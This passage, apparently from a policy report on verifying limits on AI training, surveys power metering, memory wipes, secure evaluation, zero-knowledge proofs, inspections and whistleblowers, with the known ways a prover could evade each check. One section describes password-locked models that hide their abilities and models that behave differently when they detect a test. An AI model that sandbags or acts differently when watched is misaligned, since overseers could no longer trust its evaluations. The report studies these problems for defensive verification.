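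A classifier like this learns what forbidden work looks like from examples, and a prover may invent a disguise that isn't among them. To avoid this problem, the verifier in Kimpson's supply-current study of November 2026 records only the work that the prover has declared, then treats anything that looks different as suspicious.

Kimpson clamped a coil around the power cable of one H200 chip and took 199,808 readings a second, for 23.4 hours in all. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The hidden work was training a small language model with 168 million weights, disguised in five ways. For example, the chip alternated between training and serving, or ran both at once as separate programs. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training.

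Kimpson also ran the software as a continuous monitor on a separate day. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, the shortest of which lasted five seconds, with a typical delay of three seconds. An earlier alarm was still on when 47 of the episodes began. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip could be much higher. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce more than 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could limit their investigations to alarms raised on many chips at once, which would suit the search for a large training run, but Kimpson tested just one chip.

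The recordings of declared work are the weak point, because inspectors have to make them on the prover's own chips. If inspectors forget to record a declared job, the monitor will usually raise constant alarms when that job runs, so someone will notice the mistake. Training during the recordings is more dangerous. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the monitor's alarm threshold. The monitor then no longer detected training that ran alongside inference at full speed, and it gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still flagged undisguised training, so a simple test with a known training run would not have exposed the problem. Inspectors therefore need to control what runs during the recordings. They also need to spread the recordings over several days, because with a reference from one short session, the monitor wrongly flagged 29% of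 the same kind of work on other days.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared, and ordinary scientific computing set off the monitor almost continuously. The method would therefore suit a site that runs a few standard jobs much better than a cloud company whose customers run whatever they like. A classifier avoids this problem but can mistake one kind of job for another. On Kimpson's recordings, one published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier labelled all prompt reading as training. The other version mostly avoided this mistake but entirely missed the hardest case of hidden training.

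### Metering a whole data centre

Metering the building's power supply would take much less equipment than putting a probe on every chip. Inspectors could learn little from the size of the load alone, but a large training run also makes the load rise and fall regularly. About once a second, thousands of chips pause their calculations to exchange adjustments to the weights, and their power use falls by roughly 30% during each pause.

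Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a way to find this rhythm even when it drifts, as it does when one slow chip delays all the others. Their software cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping slices and measures how strong each frequency is in each slice. It then looks for a path through the slices that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around. The score of the best path is

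$$V=\frac{1}{N}\max\left[\sum_{j} L_{k_j,j}-\sum_{j}\left|k_j-k_{j-1}\right|\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of slices, $k_j$ is the frequency step that the path occupies in slice $j$, and $L$ measures how far that frequency stands out from the others in the slice. The second sum penalises jumps. Training gives a high score because one path can follow its rhythm, while the power used for inference fluctuates at many frequencies at once.

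In simulations where training replaced inference as the site's main load, this method detected at least 96% of five-minute recordings of undisguised training and raised false alarms on 1% of inference recordings. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight disguises. Inserting random pauses hid at most 24% of the recordings and made training take 2.6 times as long. Greatly varying how much data the model processed between updates was the only disguise that worked well. The best version hid 73% of the recordings without slowing the chips, but in a small experiment the model needed 93% more computing to learn equally well. If the run of $10^{25}$ FLOP on 10,000 diverted chips needed the same proportion of extra computing, it would take 56 days instead of 29. A longer run gives the verifier more chances to catch it, and after a full day the method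 had detected 87% of runs with this disguise.

These results come from simulated data centres, and Kimpson and colleagues had no real measurements to check their model of inference against. Other regular activity, such as batches of inference jobs or the chips' own power controls, can produce a similar rhythm. A prover could also smooth out the rhythm by putting a large battery between the chips and the meter, without losing any computing power. Operators may want such batteries anyway, to protect the electricity grid. The verifier could then meter the battery, whose charging and discharging would follow the same rhythm.

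A more serious limitation is that training always made up at least 20% of the simulated load. Nobody has shown that a meter on the main supply could detect a 1% diversion. Meters on each row of servers would help if the prover concentrated the hidden training run in a few rows, but much less if it spread the run across the site.

### Filling memory with random data

A hidden job also needs memory for its data, such as the weights of the model it is training. If the verifier can have the memory filled with other data, there is no room left to store the hidden job's data.

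*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes timed challenges for chips that the verifier doesn't trust. In one, the chip must hold a block of data in its fast memory and calculate hashes from it on request. If the prover has moved the data elsewhere to free up space, the slower connection delays the reply. Other challenges are puzzles that keep the chip's processors busy, so a late answer suggests that the chip was doing something else. Monfared and colleagues regard the results as indications of use, not proof. The puzzles also take computing time and electricity that the prover could have used for declared work.

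A memory wipe goes further by overwriting everything. Amodo is developing wipes alongside its pilot, and *Memory Wipes*, a post by samdorey, describes its first experiments. The verifier sends a random starting number. The prover's machine uses it to calculate a long series of values, each of which depends on several earlier ones, and writes them across its memory. The verifier then asks for the values at random locations and allows a thousandth of a second for each reply, enough to look up a stored value but not to recalculate a missing one. On Amodo's hardware, the main processor could calculate 40,900 hashes in that time, while recalculating a missing value would take at least 65,536.

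That margin is narrow, since a secretly installed processor 1.7 times as fast could beat it. But a stored value should normally arrive in well under a millisecond, so the verifier could set a stricter limit.

Amodo first tried the basic method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with H200s. The firm's first published times left out part of the security requirement. Its corrected estimate is 43 minutes for one compute tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, not counting disks.

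Disks take far longer. The drive Amodo tested was advertised as writing 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 160 over a full terabyte, which took an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 system could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might shorten this, though Amodo hasn't yet tested it.

The machine also needs a little memory for the wiping software. Amodo hopes to keep this below one gibibyte, enough for about half a billion weights at two bytes each. That is too small for a frontier model but large enough for the instructions for restarting a hidden job. All the machines that can exchange data have to be wiped together, or the prover could move the hidden model from one to another. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

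### Combining power, memory and declared records

Power readings are much more useful when the verifier can also re-run the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much additional knowledge would reduce the hidden work that a meter can't rule out. Each row of the table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of the A100's rated capacity |
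|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the calculations of a real language model | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold chip | 5.9% |

The second row is hard to achieve because the prover controls the chip's clock speed, which affects how much energy each operation uses. Without knowing the clock speed, re-running the work barely helps, and the limit stays near 100%. A power meter can't measure clock speed. An antenna beside the rack might detect it, but nobody has a working system. The third row depends on an assumption about what the prover would want to run. That assumption is reasonable for today's models, but Kimpson and colleagues tested only two versions of one model's calculations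 and don't claim that all useful work uses as much energy.

Even 5.9% is too much to enforce a low compute ceiling. If the same limit applied to a million H100s, the prover could complete $10^{25}$ hidden FLOP in two days, though reaching $10^{27}$ would take more than six months.

Cankaya suggests using the declared records to narrow the gap further. Data from network taps, memory probes and re-runs would go into a simulation of how busy each part of the machine was, which the verifier would compare with the tokens or training updates the machine produced. When Cankaya described this, other researchers were still working on it and had published no results.

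Memory wipes limit how long a hidden run can last, because a run that loses its weights has to start again unless the prover has saved a copy. Network taps and shielding make it hard to save one outside the site, since a 1.2-terabyte checkpoint would take about 60 years to leak out at the rate MIRI would tolerate. The prover would need to reload its declared models and data after a wipe, and the verifier would first need to check the stored copies against their hashes.

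How often the verifier must wipe the site's machines depends on how much hidden work the other checks could miss. To keep a 1% diversion below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the verifier would have to wipe all the monitored machines at least every 29 days. At Amodo's estimated speeds, this would take about 0.1% of the site's computing time if only working memory needed wiping, and about 3% if disks did too. If the other checks could miss 5.9% of rated capacity, the verifier would have to wipe the machines every two days. That would take 1.5% of computing time without disks and about a third with them, not counting the time to reload the declared work.

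The best combination for a treaty would therefore be current probes that look for undeclared kinds of work, re-runs of the declared jobs, network taps and an occasional wipe. For a ceiling of $10^{27}$ FLOP, where a wipe every few months would be enough, this might take less than 1% of the site's computing time. For a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP it isn't practical yet, because a 1% diversion would require wiping the disks every three days, which would take a quarter of the site's time. Data centres that kept their disks apart from the computing machines might avoid much of that loss, and Amodo plans to study such designs.

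## Examining secret models without handing them over

Even if a site's chips did only the declared work, one of the declared models could still be dangerous. The verifier therefore has to test models that it isn't allowed to see. It also has to search conversations and training data for forbidden uses without reading them. Ideally it learns only the result, such as "pass" or "fail".

The verifier also has reasons to keep its tests secret. Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* that a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge. A prover who has seen the questions can also train a model to pass the test.

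### What nuclear inspectors learned

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for three decades. A detector beside a warhead records radiation, from which an expert could infer parts of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. This device analyses the measurement and shows only a pass or a fail. Cankaya describes two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, while TRIS uses custom hardware to perform one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

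An information barrier can run an attribute test, which checks whether the object has agreed properties, such as more than a certain mass of plutonium. A fake with the same properties would pass. A template test instead compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead known to be genuine. It is harder to fool, but the two sides must first agree on a genuine warhead and keep its secret recording safe.

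A hash is a nearly perfect template for an AI model, since changing a single weight changes the hash. Attribute tests for AI models are much weaker. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Trained experts could check that measurement against an objective standard, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI system will cause harm.

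Some warhead checks use no electronics. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one that sends neutrons through the warhead into detectors, where they leave visible bubbles. The warhead's owner secretly preloads each detector with enough bubbles that a genuine warhead would bring them all to the same total. If a genuine warhead would add 300 at one spot and 450 at another, the owner preloads 700 and 550. If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 at both spots and learns nothing about the design, while a fake produces an uneven pattern.

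The owner might cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors goes with the warhead under test and which goes with a genuine one. An owner who has prepared one set for a fake has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and less than a 0.1% chance of getting through ten rounds undetected. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge check because it shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

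Rival states have never trusted complex electronics to the same degree. The owner fears that an information barrier contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector fears that it contains a hidden switch that lets a fake pass the test. Each would have to prove that something is absent, and every added circuit is another place to hide it. The inspector can't take the device apart after use to check, because the owner won't hand over a device that may have stored secrets. Just receiving data through a glass fibre takes a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says that securing such processors takes years even when only one government has to trust them. Testing an AI model needs far more computing than analysing a radiation spectrum, so a computer that both sides trust to do it is a long way off.

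### Three computers that must agree

Cankaya's "secure evaluation environment" avoids the need for one. It would contain at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would stand in a sealed and guarded part of the prover's data centre, and might take up only three server racks. The clusters should come from different suppliers and share little code, so that one flaw can't compromise all of them. A check would go as follows:

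1. The verifier sends a challenge through a one-way link, naming the hashes it wants to examine.
2. The prover supplies the original records and the details needed to repeat the computation. Optical splitters give every cluster the same copy.
3. Each cluster hashes the records and compares the results with the hashes that the verifier received earlier.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation, then runs software that looks for violations, such as an unapproved model or a forbidden use.
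5. The clusters compare their verdicts. A result leaves only if they agree, and both governments receive it.

If the records pass, the result contains only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If they fail, the result can identify the hashes of the suspicious data. A prover who can't produce a matching record fails the challenge outright. If a computation doesn't reproduce or the clusters disagree, an investigation follows, since either could be due to a technical fault.

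Repeating a model's computation requires fast AI chips, which are too complex to trust. Cankaya proposes that each party control these chips with its own, much simpler processor. The processor sends the chips the inputs but not the prover's declared result, then compares their output with that result itself. A sabotaged chip can't fake a match because it has no access to the declared result. A new safety test has no declared result to withhold, so it lacks this protection and relies more on the clusters reaching the same answer independently.

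Researchers have built a similar system on a small scale called TrustGuard, which Cankaya cites. It places a simple "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases only results that match. A prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough for engineers to attempt a mathematical proof that it works correctly. The full evaluation environment is still only a design, and Cankaya hasn't settled how to supply it with power or instructions securely.

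### A data centre in a neutral country

Harack and colleagues would instead send the secret material to a "neutral mutually verified data centre", preferably in a country not strongly aligned with either side. Both governments would inspect the building and its equipment, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each government might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers' memory if someone attacked the site.

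The prover could encrypt a newly trained model with two keys, one from each government, before it left the training site, so that neither side could open it alone. If the only copy was encrypted this way, the prover couldn't use the model until it had passed the tests and the verifier had released its key. This would give the prover a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also let the verifier delay a rival's most valuable model.

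Inside the data centre, Harack and colleagues would rely on trusted execution environments to keep each side's data from the other. As a small precedent, Harack reports that the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic held a demonstration in which the parties inspected the code together, then ran it on data they kept secret from one another. Harack considers this technology probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't assume it can protect state secrets. Guards and inspections at a neutral site would at least make physical attacks harder. Harack and colleagues think construction could start immediately, although they acknowledge that some security problems have no publicly known solution.

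Human experts could also work there when automated tests gave an unclear result. Harack and colleagues suggest that an expert might examine agreed parts of the data and send out one yes-or-no judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both governments could see from outside. Because the experts would remember what they saw, they might then have to stay away from government and AI companies for years or, in an extreme case, live in isolation.

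The choice of location affects whose secrets are at greater risk. In Cankaya's design, the prover's data never leaves its own facility, even in encrypted form, but the verifier's secret test questions would have to enter a building the prover controls. Cankaya also points out that an evaluation environment in every data centre creates many places where secrets could leak. It might be best to examine ordinary records at the prover's sites and run secret safety tests in a neutral data centre. A government may still refuse to send its military models abroad, and the verifier would then have to risk its questions or use less sensitive ones.

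### How a yes or no can leak secrets

Each yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so twenty answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. If a treaty allowed 1,000 answers a year, the verifier could learn at most 1,000 bits a year, which is negligible next to the eight trillion bits of a one-terabyte model. A limit on questions therefore protects the weights very well, but not short secrets such as encryption keys, which typically have only 128 or 256 bits.

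A single answer from a model can also be valuable to the verifier. Harack and colleagues imagine a verifier who tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern. If it doesn't, the verifier has learned how to hide from the prover's weapons. The prover would want to read the test first, but it could then prepare the model to pass.

Harack and colleagues have no complete solution to this conflict. Their suggestions include having experts from neutral countries examine the test and randomly replacing some of its secret questions with public ones. If the test then behaves very differently from its description, the verifier may have hidden another purpose in it. The prover could also refuse a suspicious test, although frequent refusals would look like an attempt to hide something.

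Deliberate faults can leak information here too, as they can with network taps, because the verifier's own cluster sees the prover's secrets and could choose when to disagree with the others. The limit on faults that Cankaya proposes doesn't hold the leak to one bit per fault, since the verifier learns more if it also sees which test failed. With up to five faults in 1,000 tests, the number of bits that the cluster can send is

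$$\log_2\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{1000}{i}\approx 43.$$

If the environment reported only the total number of faults after all 1,000 tests, there would be six possible reports, or about 2.6 bits. This seems well worth doing, because Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could matter here. But investigators would learn about a real problem later and in less detail.

### Zero-knowledge proofs for AI models

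A mathematical version of the warhead check could remove the need for an evaluation environment. The prover would run the model itself and supply a proof of the kind mentioned earlier, which the verifier can check without seeing the weights.

To make such a proof, the prover first replaces the model's calculations with whole-number arithmetic, then expresses every step as an equation. The proof system combines the equations into polynomials. If the prover has falsified a step, the polynomial it claims will differ from the true one. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ in one variable can agree at no more than $d$ points, so a check at a random point among $N$ possible values misses the difference with probability at most

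$$\frac{d}{N}.$$

The proof system in *Sable* draws these points from about $2^{124}$ values, so the chance that a false proof passes by luck is negligible. To make a proof zero-knowledge, the prover also masks the values it reveals with random numbers.

Proofs like these have become much faster. Cankaya cites two earlier systems, ZKML and zkLLM. *Sable* reports its own measurements and describes FlashProve, which Anthropic developed at about the same time.

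| System | Largest model in these results | Measured proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | 81 million weights | About an hour on 128 processor cores | Yes |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens on one A100 | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one RTX PRO 6000 | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one H100, in batches of 24 | Yes |

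In 2025 Harack and colleagues called zero-knowledge proofs impractical at scale, but said that dramatic progress could make them the best option. For random checks of short answers, that progress has largely happened. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could process 3,200 answers of up to 1,024 tokens in about eight hours. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights used per token, a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about two days. Leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but a government could easily afford the computing time even if a model took several times as long.

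More seriously, the proof covers a whole-number version of the model, which gives somewhat different answers. In *Sable*'s version of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, the most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a standard text. That version scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. FlashProve's version differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. A company would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proof to cover the model they use.

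FlashProve also has narrow guarantees. By default, each proof checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text before it. An optional setting covers every token of a stored answer but applies a looser test. Neither setting checks the random choices that models usually make between likely words, and a shortened answer passes as a complete one. *Sable* checks all of this, but each proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, so proving one answer in a thousand would add 4 to 5% to the time spent running the model. It does so for up to 16,384 tokens, and the AI agents that a rival would most want to examine may work through far longer texts.

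Some fast proofs gradually reveal the model's weights. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a record of a computation by a 7-billion-weight model in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one. But the protocol reveals randomly chosen parts of the computation, including some of the weights. *Sable* would leak a secret model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. FlashProve hides the weights for at most 688,127 batches per commitment, and *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design that removes this limit by using a new mask for each proof.

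Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that processing a challenge of 512 tokens took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. At that rate, processing a training step of 4 million tokens in 512-token pieces would take almost 12 days for the larger model, and a big run has many thousands of steps. Re-running sampled segments in an evaluation environment will probably continue to require much less computation.

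Zero-knowledge proofs protect only the prover's secrets. The prover must see the verifier's questions to run the model and produce the proof, so a secret test wouldn't stay secret after its first use. Proofs are therefore better suited to checking ordinary answers than to running safety tests.

### How much a passed test proves

Showing that a company uses the model it submitted for testing is the easier part. The prover commits to the weights before it learns the test questions, and the verifier later re-runs a sample of real answers on the tested model, as it would under an approved-models rule. The commitment must also cover the software and standing instructions around the model.

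It is much harder to show that the test would have found a dangerous ability. Users often discover new abilities for months after a model's release, so Harack and colleagues treat a test result as a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that fails to explain how to make a weapon during the test might still do so with a better prompt or further training.

A prover can also hide an ability deliberately. Harack and colleagues describe a model locked so that it performs poorly until someone enters a secret password. Testers can try to uncover hidden abilities by training a copy of the model a little further, but this may not work if the lock leaves no trace of the ability. They could also search the training code and data for the lock, though Harack and colleagues aren't sure that even experts with full access would find it.

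Another approach is to train several small models on known data with the prover's method, and measure how their abilities grow with more computing power. If the large model scores far below the trend, the prover may be hiding something. This would catch a crude attempt to make a whole model look weak, but it seems less likely to reveal one narrow ability, such as designing a pathogen, in a model that performs normally on everything else.

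Models may also behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A treaty verifier would have an unusual advantage, because the evaluation environment can compare a model's test answers with its recorded answers to real customers. A large difference would be a warning sign. But these records won't help with a dangerous request that no customer has made, and the model might recognise a test of that request as a test.

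Testing models one at a time can miss what they do together. A prover could take several models that each pass the tests and connect them into a system that would fail. Harack and colleagues suggest strict declarations of how the models in a system exchange data and which models direct others, but they say it isn't clear which tests would catch this evasion.

The two governments also have to agree on what a score means. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier might prove that a model scored below a limit and still not know whether the limit makes anyone safer. Methods for interpreting a model's internal calculations don't settle the question yet either. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods don't provide evidence that all experts would accept. A treaty could reasonably block the release of a model that fails a test, but it shouldn't exempt a model that passes from the limit on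 training compute.

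## Using inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence

Many of the devices described so far are still prototypes or designs, but inspectors could enter a data centre as soon as its government let them in. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. People can also learn things that no sensor measures, such as whether officials have ordered a secret project. Of the eight treaty proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven rely on site inspections and five on whistleblower protection.

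### Inspecting a data centre

Most of the work would be ordinary physical checking. Guards would record who enters and search them on the way out, since a one-terabyte model fits on a thumb-sized drive. Inside, inspectors would compare the cables with an agreed plan, because a single extra cable could carry data around a network tap. They would check that the server seals were intact and had the right serial numbers. They would also take a few randomly chosen parts, such as network cards, to a laboratory.

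Checking a random sample keeps the work manageable, as it does with records. If a state had tampered with 5% of a site's servers, inspectors who opened 63 at random would have a 96% chance of opening at least one of those, though they would still have to recognise the tampering. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors check only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only for interference with the remote monitoring. This would also limit how much inspectors learn about the company's technology.

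Ansari considers physical inspection deployable now, but notes that it is labour-intensive and that visits leave gaps. The most demanding form of audit in Ansari's review combines short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who proposed it said it wasn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

### What missile inspectors learned

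The best precedent for two rivals inspecting each other is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the official American history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), President Reagan ordered the creation of an inspection agency in January 1988, and the first inspections could start on 1 July. The IAEA, by contrast, had existed for more than a decade before its members agreed on a model for inspections.

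Early American estimates were that the work would require up to 400 staff and cost more than $120 million a year (over $300 million in today's money). The United States could inspect 130 Soviet sites, the Soviet Union could inspect 31 American ones, and escorts had to accompany every visiting team. The FBI chose one of the agency's deputy directors, who was responsible for counterintelligence.

A typical INF Treaty inspection team had ten members. In his talk *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie, the inspection agency's first director, lists a military officer in charge, a civilian deputy, missile operators, technical specialists, analysts and two linguists. He thought the leader mattered more than any of the specialists. The teams could visit only listed sites and look only for listed equipment, so they did not have "anyplace, anytime" access.

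#### Telling two missiles apart

Inspectors used neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, a similar-looking missile with a longer range. The readings differed because the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an American team measured both types at Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results. These measurements became the benchmarks for later inspections. If a reading differed from the SS-25 benchmark by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the missile's canister. Inspectors could also have one canister, picked at random, opened regardless of the readings.

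This worked because the two governments had agreed in advance on the instrument, the tolerance and how to respond to a suspicious reading. They could also accept a very wide tolerance, since three warheads are easy to distinguish from one. Few differences between permitted and forbidden AI are that large, which is another reason to start with rules that only a big violation would break.

At Votkinsk, a factory that had assembled SS-20s and still assembled SS-25s, up to 30 American inspectors watched the gates day and night. They used cameras, ground sensors and an infrared device that measured the outline of everything leaving. The SS-25's second stage was within six inches of the size of the SS-20's, so the inspectors also installed an X-ray machine to measure the stage inside the railcar.

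The X-ray machine caused the worst dispute at the site. In March 1990 Soviet officials had not yet agreed that it was ready for use, and they sent out three missile railcars that had not been X-rayed. The American secretary of state protested formally. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries spent five days at the factory and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the machine was in use by the end of the month. Parties to an AI treaty should expect similar arguments over network taps, and will need engineers who can meet at short notice. Permission to use a device may also not last. START, a later treaty on long-range missiles, kept the inspectors at Votkinsk but did not allow them to use X-rays, according to the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

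#### Surprise visits

Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60. The host had to get the team to the site within nine hours. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to demand an inspection of any facility in any member state, which may not refuse. Yet Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used this right. One likely reason is that demanding such an inspection amounts to a public accusation, while using an annual quota does not. An AI treaty would benefit from a quota of short-notice inspections that both sides are expected to use up.

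A state given nine hours' warning of an inspection has plenty of time to stop a training run and delete its files, though too little to hide a missile base. Surprise visits to data centres are therefore useful mainly for finding hardware, such as undeclared chips or cables. To check software, the verifier still needs records made while the chips were running.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

A large covert project involves many people, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the GPT-4 paper, 529 in the Llama 3 paper and 1,254 in the Gemini paper. These counts probably leave out many others who would notice something, such as construction workers and suppliers' staff. If $n$ people know of a violation and each independently has a probability $q$ of reporting it, the sampling formula from the first section gives the chance of at least one report.

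| People who know | Chance of a report if $q$ is 1% | Chance if $q$ is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% |
| 287 | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 | Over 99.9% | 71% |

A government would choose loyal people, watch them closely and tell most of them very little, so both $n$ and $q$ could be low. AI will probably reduce $n$ further by taking over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect people would still run the organisation and maintain the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that small sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. Human sources are therefore least useful for finding the small hidden sites that satellites also miss.

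Someone under surveillance can't safely report by phone or computer, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that a long visit didn't give a whistleblower away. The prover would also load its declarations onto a computer there, so that employees who had noticed nothing wrong could help check them. An employee could read the part about their own work, such as a claim that their team spent March on a chatbot, and say whether it was true, without either government's representative seeing the screen.

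The prover might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the visitors against published papers and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. Sending everyone would be impractical at companies such as TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

Rewards could encourage people to report violations. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty might also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently, to discourage invented stories.

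Interviews may catch even people who mean to reveal nothing, because those who have agreed on a lie can contradict each other on details. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that an interviewed researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a frightened witness would be unlikely to speak freely in front of an official from home. The scientific evidence doesn't establish that today's polygraphs are reliable for screening. Better lie detectors would help, and *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal, recommends speeding up their development. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend this because governments could abuse the technology.

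Whistleblower programmes could work less well in China than in the United States, even under identical rules. American companies face an active press and courts that can rule against the government, and their employees often leak information. A Chinese engineer would run a greater risk by talking, particularly if they had relatives still in the country. American whistleblowers would also be at risk by default, since giving defence secrets to a foreign government is a serious crime. Both countries would therefore have to legalise narrowly defined reports to the verifier. Even then, the United States might learn less from whistleblowers than China would, and have to rely more on its other methods.

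### National intelligence

Spying and intercepting communications don't require the prover's permission, so they are the main human methods for projects whose staff will never meet an inspector. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. They would leave spying to those agencies rather than give an international body the power to do it. Scher notes that arms control treaties since the 1970s, from SALT I to New START, have accepted some of this work by authorising each side's own technical monitoring and forbidding the other side to interfere with it.

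China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949, according to Victor (2024) in *China's Thickening Information Fog*. AI may make technical collection less reliable everywhere. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will flood agencies with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. But it adds that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where spies will operate.

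Even correct intelligence can be hard to use as evidence. If the United States shows China an intercepted message about a hidden data centre, China learns which channel to close. If it shares only its conclusion, other countries have to trust it, and many remember the American claims in 2003 about Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. A tip is more useful when it tells inspectors where to look, because they can show what they find openly without revealing the source, although the inspected state may still guess how they knew.

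### Verifying limits on research

Some treaty drafts would limit algorithm research as well as cap computing. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms that governments could use to check those research limits. The paper leaves open exactly what to ban, but assumes a treaty like that of Scher and colleagues, aimed at research that would advance the most capable AI. The ban might also cover AI chip design and research that would undermine verification, such as ways to train a model across many distant sites.

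Experiments can be very small. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers made about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around $10^{21}$ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computation in under four days, and the draft treaty would let anyone own 16 without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

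Some factors would also help a ban on this research work. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Making the research a crime would deter most of them, and Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level.

Scher relies mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence to detect secret projects. At declared companies, AI systems would read the code and report only suspected violations. This would require proof that the AI systems had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked them. A prover might also discover a better training method on a small hidden cluster but need a large, monitored data centre to make full use of it. Inspectors who reviewed the training code there could notice a technique that nobody had published or declared. An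 unexplained jump in a model's abilities would also be a warning sign, though not proof.

Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be and considers secret data centres the hardest problem. If AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden site may need chips but almost no researchers, so few people would be able to report it.

#### The danger to science and privacy

A ceiling on training mainly affects companies with large data centres, but limits on research would restrict what individuals may study and publish. The measures Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' work devices, review of papers before publication, workplaces without personal phones, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A register of "high-risk" researchers and access to their files would help any government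 that wanted to silence critics.

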